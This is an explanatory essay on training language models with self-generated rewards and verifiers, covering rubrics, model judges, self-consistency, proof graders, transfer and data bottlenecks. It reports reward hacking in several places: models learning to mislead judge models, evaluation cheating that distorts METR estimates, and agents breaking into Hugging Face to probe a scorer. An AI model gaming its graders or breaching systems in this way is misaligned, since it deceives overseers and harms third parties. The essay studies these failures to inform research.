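Reward hacking means scoring well with the checker without doing what the task was meant to require. Even a small flaw in a checker can cause a lot of it, partly because learners need hard tasks, on which correct attempts can be rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and also 1% of wrong ones. If only 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the attempts it accepts will be wrong.

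| Attempts that are correct | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The checker is the same in every row, but on the hardest tasks most of what it rewards is wrong. GRPO makes this worse because it gives the largest advantage to a success that is the only one in its group. If that success is false, training pushes the model strongly towards the mistake.

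Longer training also exposes rarer flaws in the checker. If one attempt in 100,000 happens to exploit a flaw, a researcher who tests the checker on 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, the exploit would appear about 53 times even if the model learned nothing from it. In practice, each reward makes the model more likely to repeat the exploit, so a checker's error rate before training may be a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards.

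Cheating can distort evaluations as well as training. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

In another case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR judged in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Both cases come from evaluations, but a developer who trained on such attempts without noticing the cheating would reward it.

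### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgement of quality into separate criteria, each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

R = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to stating a safe dose, 1.0 to explaining when to call a doctor, 0.9 to avoiding aspirin and 0.3 to a reassuring tone. An answer that does everything except explain when to call a doctor scores 2.2/3.2, or 0.69.

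Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on a single overall mark from 1 to 10, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

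Human knowledge still mattered. In a smaller experiment, training on a single overall mark gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Training on rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%, so about a third of the gain disappeared.

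The HealthBench figures need some caution because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined this possibility by training models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models from different companies then regraded the answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how often all three frontier models rejected credit that the training grader had newly begun to give on a criterion.

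| Grader used in training | Agreement with the three models | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the credit the medical model had newly gained was undeserved. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving until training ended. The weak grader typically erred by accepting half of a two-part criterion, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting a related topic in place of the right one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

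A better grader could not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The three frontier models compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained in the strong-grader medical run. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

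Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. A model can therefore raise its score by adding claims, even if some are false. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each training configuration only once.

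Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so that a model gains less from a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check exactly, and shows the judging model only the context it needs. Both methods work with the existing criteria, so neither adds one that the rubric's author forgot.

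### Models as judges

A developer can skip the rubric and have a model give each answer an overall score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training on such scores in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and taught smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training other models, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the results separately.

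Most models trained against judges that gave a score immediately eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this decline, and giving the judge a rubric did not prevent it.

Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also got higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, with a rapid rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. These judges seemed to solve the problem, but when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the models, they found it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge. Changing the judge's instructions to counter this did not help.

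The same outputs misled a different judge on another test. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a baseline model's answers about 90% of the time. This placed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable system. A developer who used a second judge to confirm the first would have concluded that training had gone very well. The result also casts some doubt on the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, although that panel did detect the problems it was meant to find.

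A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how it would perform in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to ordinary reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge led to outputs that GPT-OSS-120B also scored too highly.

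Reasoning judges also take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judges as to train the models.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

A model can also reward itself without a separate judge. In the most common version, the model answers a question several times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the majority. R-Zero uses the majority answer to label the mathematics questions it writes. Agreement measures how consistent the model is, so the reward is useful only where the model's most common answer tends to be right.

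In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement among the model's answers worked at least as well as using the answer key. Later, the answers agreed more and more while accuracy fell. They also tried many settings and four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

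The collapse follows from what the reward does. In their analysis, a complete update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives a particular answer 45% of the time, more often than any other. Three complete updates would raise its share to 69%, 86% and then 94%, whether or not the answer is correct. (Real training moves only part of this distance at each step.)

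This account fits an experiment in which researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed between right and wrong.

The number of problems also matters. When every run lasted 600 training steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but runs on 512 or more collapsed. Even when He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, training improved its scores on other mathematics tests.

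Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In a simplified model where each problem has two possible answers, the preference for one of them is

z_i = u_i + λv

Here z_i is the logarithm of the odds that the learner gives the first answer to problem i. The term u_i affects only that problem, v is a bias that affects all problems, such as a tendency to give short answers, and λ is the strength of that bias. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem.

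Adding problems therefore slows down the learning of individual answers and gives the shared bias more time to grow. The bias stops growing once the learner is confident enough, which in the main version of the model means giving its preferred answer more than 79% of the time. If the bias has become too strong by then, the learner ends up giving the same answer to everything. In simulations, this happened above a critical number of problems,

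N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ²G)

where G is larger when the learner starts out less confident. If it initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. A λ of 0.1 then puts the limit at about 500 problems, and a λ of 0.2 puts it at about 130.

Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the theory's predictions about whether a given run would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

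A model's judgement of its own work can be more useful when it checks something other than an answer's popularity. In a study by He and colleagues, a model solved puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, then checked its own arithmetic, which is easier than finding the solution. Around training step 200, its rewards became less accurate, apparently because it was exploiting its own checking, but they recovered and its solutions kept improving. The accuracy of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. However, a program could check these puzzles perfectly, so the results mainly show that self-checking can work where a perfect checker already exists.

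### Trained proof graders

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade because no program can check them exactly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade them. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own mark and s is the mathematician's.

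A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invented the faults it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, also on marks from mathematicians, to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark. Including its verdict in the first grader's reward raised the quality of the first grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second grader itself measured this improvement.

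The model that writes proofs gets 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for assessing it accurately. A flawed proof gets 0.24 if the model accurately describes the flaw, and nothing if the model claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing as many mistakes as possible before finishing.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. The researchers had it examine each new proof many times and used the second grader's method to check any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark passed this check, the proof got that mark. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to a mathematician or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking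 entirely.

Repeated checking helps if the grader sometimes detects an error. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular error, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the grader never detects that kind of error, more analyses will not help.

The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the system's own grader. The system used a lot of computation, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before its first revision.

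DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence here that a trained grader can replace an exact checker. But mathematicians had to teach both graders first, and mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid. Critics may agree much less often about an essay, so a grader trained on their marks would have a less definite standard to learn.

### Diplomacy

Even with a perfect checker, a system can learn the wrong things if it trains with the wrong partners. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe, and a computer can apply the rules and score the result without error. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk but still need to help each other, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack.

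*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where self-play works much as it does in Go. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent playing against agents trained on human games did no better than average. When one of those agents played against copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin.

DORA had learned a way of playing that worked with other copies of itself, much as driving on the left works only where everyone else does it. Its score correctly measured how well it played with those copies, but not how well it would play with people. The guarantee behind self-play in games like Go does not cover this case.

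*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) makes the same point about language. If a game involved free conversation, agents that learned only from each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The researchers kept self-play but penalised the agent for moving too far from a model of human play, much as GRPO penalises a model for drifting from a reference copy. In a tournament of 200 games, two versions of their agent had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

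The rules of Diplomacy are enough to score a game, but AI systems had to learn the players' conventions from human games. They will likely also need human examples to learn negotiation, teaching or management, where the people on the other side help determine what works.

### Physical experiments as checkers

Some results can only come from the physical world. When a machine pulls a bar of a new alloy until it breaks, the reading doesn't depend on how persuasive the proposal for the alloy was. Silver and Sutton call such readings grounded rewards.

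Experiments can still measure the wrong thing. A drug may lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks, and a system trained only on blood pressure could get better at producing such drugs. The larger problem is that experiments take time. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, and each step used the results of the one before. The table shows how long the same number of steps would take if each had to wait for an experiment.

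| Time to get a result | 10,400 steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 28 years |
| 6 months | 5,200 years |

A large laboratory could test all 512 of a step's attempts at once, but it could not start the next step until the results arrived. More chips would not shorten the wait or provide more laboratory space or patients. Jason Wei thinks this difference in iteration speed is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

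Reed extends the argument to markets and politics. He thinks the data needed to practise most kinds of work will not exist until AI systems do that work in the real economy, because nobody knows what customers or voters want until they respond. He warns that his essay makes "bombastic claims". The wait for feedback varies widely between tasks. A company with millions of website visitors can compare two designs in a day, but it may need years to find out whether it entered the right market.

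Computation can still help scientists choose more informative experiments, simulate the parts they already understand, and learn more from each result than whether it passed or failed. A laboratory test of a drug, for example, can return hundreds of measurements. But when each result takes months, sample efficiency matters most, and self-play in Go needed far more games to learn than a human professional does.

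## Carry-over to AI research and other work

Practice on tasks a computer can check would matter far more if the skill carried over to work a computer can't check. The fifth premise assumes that it does, at least for AI research.

### Networks and learning methods

People often confuse two claims about carry-over. The first is that a trained network will do well on tasks it has never practised. The second is that a learning method developed on some tasks can also be used to train networks on others. Tom Davidson separates these claims in Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train one network for chess and another for Go. Similarly, a physicist can't treat patients, though the same brain could have learned medicine.

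The two claims imply different needs for data. If a trained network's skills transferred perfectly, a model could practise mathematics and then run a hospital. If only the training methods transfer, the model needs practice tasks in running a hospital and a way to score them.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other work

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of benchmarks, with four in each. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, medicine and planning, and "other language tasks" include conversation and following instructions.

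| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved the average score on language tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which were already fairly probable outputs, so the network needs to change less. Huan and colleagues compared the models' word probabilities before and after training and found much smaller shifts in the reinforcement-learning copy. The words that became more probable in that copy were mostly logical connectives such as "But" and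 "So".

Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The base model scored only 10.7% on the planning benchmark, and a base model can fail such a test just by giving its answer in the wrong form. Planning accounts for two-thirds of the rise in other reasoning, and the imitation copy improved on it more than the reinforcement-learning copy did. Without planning, the reinforcement-learning copy's average still rose from 36.6% to 46.2%, so some of the gain seems real.

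To compare more than 20 published models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that a model also improved elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those trained by imitation, but the size of the index is hard to interpret. The reinforcement-learning copy had an index of 29.3 on language tasks, but nearly nine-tenths of that came from a single conversation test, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. This 18.2-point rise counts as a relative gain of 182% because the starting score was so low.

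Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found a less encouraging result. They compared 18 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, using 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had practised and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. The 7-billion-parameter coding version of Absolute Zero gained 30.1 points in its own field and lost 23.3 points in others.

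That loss doesn't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues' report that the same kind of training on programs raised Absolute Zero's mathematics score by 15 points. Hu and colleagues average mathematics together with law, medicine and finance, and give more weight to benchmarks with more problems, so the model could have improved at mathematics but lost more in the other fields.

The published models had learned from different data with different settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend on knowledge and judgement, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics or code improved results in the other, but didn't help much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects carried over to mathematics and code, though not reliably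 from one such subject to another. The pattern held with a different algorithm, longer training and another starting model.

Differences in the starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two teams. Huan and colleagues began with a raw base model, which could improve just by learning to use its existing abilities. The small model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so training had less general skill left to bring out.

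Other experiments also found uneven transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics practice helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at coding. Practice on code made a base model's answers so rigid that the researchers sometimes couldn't extract them on other tasks, so lower scores on those tasks don't necessarily mean that its reasoning got worse. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it did poorly on the games.

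The choice of scorer matters as well as the choice of tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies the two separately while keeping the training method the same. Practice on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model (a network that rates answers), improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as practice on checked mathematics did. But with an exact checker as the scorer, performance on open-ended requests levelled off whatever the model practised on, and further gains required a reward model. The experiments used small models that gave one answer at a time, so they do not show what happens on long tasks.

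A developer who wants broad ability may therefore have to use model judges, even though they make reward hacking more likely. Much of AI research is mathematics and code, where transfer works best, but Davidson grants that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly. He writes that if this continues, automating AI research may require practice tasks for most parts of the work.

### What a general learning method still needs

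Davidson expects learning methods, rather than networks, to carry over from AI research to other work. He expects AI researchers to find a method that needs as little real data as a person does, and developers to then apply it to one job after another. He cites two precedents. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved among hunters and can learn string theory. Developers could also test for generality by developing a method on some digital tasks, trying it on very different ones, such as specialist accounting software, and keeping only what works on both.

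His examples are all successes, but a method carries over only where its assumptions hold. AlphaZero's search needs exact rules, and the guarantee for self-play holds only when one player's gain is the other's loss. In seven-player Diplomacy, self-play alone produced an agent that could not cooperate with players trained on human games. A method that passed every digital test might depend on something those tests have in common, such as fast feedback.

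Reed doubts that AI researchers shut in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better for real work without real work to test them on. He quotes Herbie Bradley, another critic of the idea, who warns against treating an AI company as a "black box separate from the world". Reed adds that, for most jobs, the internet has descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. He argues that learning a job from such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a method that learns a thousand times more from each example learns nothing if no relevant data exists.

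Davidson answers that people could record the work. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job. Transformer reports that Reed had raised doubts about a similar plan for the chipmaker TSMC before Davidson's essay appeared. He expects the first round of recordings would not work, developers would need time to learn how to use such data, and many small delays would add up to years.

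Reed's objection is weakest for AI research, because AI companies do that work themselves. They can watch a model fail at a real experiment and design practice for it the same day. But they still depend on people who know the work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies. He told Transformer that tasks on resisting malicious instructions require experts in attacking AI systems, and that there are a limited number of them to hire.

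### Data better than people can supply

Davidson identifies two data problems that would slow a software intelligence explosion, one of which concerns quality. He defines the human-quality ceiling as roughly the best training data that developers can easily derive from human experts and things people have made. A recording of an expert designing an experiment is near the ceiling, and so is a practice task that has a model rebuild a complicated program that people wrote.

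While the best human experts still outperform an AI, its developer can buy better data from them, as OpenAI reportedly did from former investment bankers at about $150 an hour. Once the AI surpasses them, it has to generate better data itself, for example by thinking for a long time about a problem and training on the result. This is Christiano's amplification and distillation, and it takes compute that collecting data from people did not. Transformer mentions guesses that AI companies already use about 20% of their compute to generate data. With a fixed number of chips, a fivefold increase would leave no compute for anything else.

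The ceiling matters less where an exact checker exists. A mathematician can set a problem she can't solve, let a model attempt it, and have a proof assistant check the answer. A successful attempt is better than any human demonstration. Davidson accepts this and expects data quality to keep rising above the ceiling, but with more difficulty. He also notes that data in many areas has been close to human quality for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

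### New techniques without a human corpus

The other problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax, is that a new technique gives models little written material to learn from. Today's models know how Transformers work because people have written millions of tutorials and forum answers about them and programs that use them. The original paper alone would not have been enough. If an AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, nobody will have written about it, so the AI could match human researchers at the old techniques but fall behind them at its own invention.

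The AI could write the missing material itself with little compute. If it needed a million documents of 2,000 tokens each, a network with 1e11 parameters could write them with about 4e20 FLOP, a negligible fraction of the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first automated AI researcher.

But the documents help only if they are accurate, and for a new training technique, making them accurate requires experiments. If each document reported a separate experiment of 1e21 FLOP, the experiments would take 1e27 FLOP in total, a tenth of that training run. The total would fall if many documents shared one experiment and rise with any failed experiments.

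People must also learn new techniques without textbooks, and they manage with a few papers and some practice. The tax therefore exists because models need so much data, and it would disappear if they learned as efficiently as people. Davidson thinks AI would eventually be far better than people at mastering new techniques, since thousands of copies could practise the same technique at once, but he does not expect this until late in the explosion.

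### Whether later steps carry the same burden

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, because each makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose getting from human-level AI to something moderately better would take 4 months, and getting from there to superintelligence would take 1 month. If the shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

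In general, let t_n be the time that step n would take with no shortage of data, and let 1 + b_n be the factor by which the shortage lengthens it. Progress accelerates if each step is shorter than the one before:

(t_{n+1} / t_n) × (1 + b_{n+1}) / (1 + b_n) < 1

When b is the same at every step, the second fraction equals 1 and the shortage has no effect on acceleration. If b grows, the outcome depends on how strong the acceleration was initially. In Davidson's example, 1 + b would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. In the table below, each step would take 80% as long as the one before, and 1 + b grows by only a third at each step.

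| Step | No shortage | Same burden at each step | Growing burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 6.4 months | 9.6 months | 17.1 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 7.7 months | 18.2 months |

The burden may grow for a while. Davidson expects human experts to keep helping with data until fairly deep into the explosion, so later steps would have less of their help than early ones. Human writing also goes out of date gradually, so most of it still applies after one new technique but much less does after twenty. If building better data is like improving at Hex, where each equal gain in strength took ten times as much compute, each step would need more compute than the last.

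Other changes would reduce the burden. A better model can construct better data and notice more of its own mistakes, and a more efficient learner needs less data. Davidson also describes a scenario in which passing the ceiling speeds up progress. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that growing difficulty was already slowing progress, and it stops growing after the ceiling. He considers this less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling.

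Nobody has measured whether the burden is equal. Assuming it is would be fairly safe if the underlying acceleration is strong, as in Davidson's example, but unsafe if the acceleration is weak. Davidson would be surprised if the data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

Davidson takes a related problem more seriously. Some improvements to training work better when developers also use more compute and data. If holding training compute constant would halve the pace of progress, it would also halve r, the number that must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. A fall from 1.2 to 0.6, for instance, would prevent an explosion. Davidson classes this as a shortage of compute, not data. But self-generated experience replaces human data with compute, so the two shortages are hard to distinguish when the stock of chips is fixed.

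A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter version of the essay raises a different objection. Good researchers have taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and they have to renew it as their field changes. The reader suspects that an AI that needs far more examples than a person could not do this, so an explosion might not begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people.

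Davidson's essay gives a partial answer. When AI first matches human researchers overall, people would still do the parts of the work for which little data exists. Without their help, an AI could compensate by checking its work constantly and thinking for very long periods. These remedies might be enough to start an explosion, but they become less useful as it continues, because people fall further behind and every extra check takes compute.

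### How much of AI research can be checked

Self-generated experience can improve an AI researcher most directly at the parts of the job that a computer can score.

| Part of AI research | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Time it and compare the outputs | Very little |
| Lowering a model's prediction error | Train a model and measure the error | The gain may appear only in large models |
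| Raising a benchmark score | Run the benchmark | The score may rise without the intended ability |
| Choosing what to study | See what later research builds on it | It takes years, and luck plays a part |
| Judging how important a result is | Ask other researchers | They may disagree |

Even the work in the second row is harder than it looks. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of well-known improvements on a small language model with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any model size together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, brought no training gain in these tests, although many large models use it. An automated researcher that judged ideas by small experiments could have discarded it.

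Josephson estimates that improvements of this kind, especially the Transformer, account for perhaps 99% of the compute that better algorithms have saved. Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson partly agrees, but points out that "small" at a leading company can now mean hundreds of high-end chips. He relied mostly on published work to divide improvements into the two kinds, since his team tested only one small model.

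Interconnects' 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress* argues that the checkable parts of AI research are not its bottleneck. Researchers look through data, form hunches and sometimes commit a large training run to one. When the Tülu 3 team added a small set of instruction-following examples, the model also became better at mathematics, a lucky result that no score would have led them to. A reader replied that forecasts of an intelligence explosion already assume AI that beats people at all of research, including its messy parts. The reply describes the forecasts fairly but doesn't explain how an AI would learn those parts.

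*You can’t skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: how many experiments someone runs, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them, which is the factor closest to research taste. Running copies of a model in parallel increases the number of experiments, and a better learning algorithm increases how much the model learns from each.

Developers could make part of research taste checkable by asking a model to predict which of two training methods will work better, running both, and rewarding correct predictions. A model that practised on thousands of such pairs might become good at predicting results. It would not learn which questions are worth asking, and checking each prediction would take enough compute to run both experiments.

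### Automated research at AI companies

AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. They use it more as models improve, and they often put new models to work internally before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The publication Transformer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", but Transformer itself says that so far the systems work only as assistants to human programmers.

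Experts disagree about whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. CSET warns that new data may not settle the matter, because experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, and the same data can fit more than one of them. For example, growing use of AI could look like the start of an acceleration to someone who thinks engineering limits progress, but someone who thinks the limit is choosing the right problems would want to know who is choosing them.
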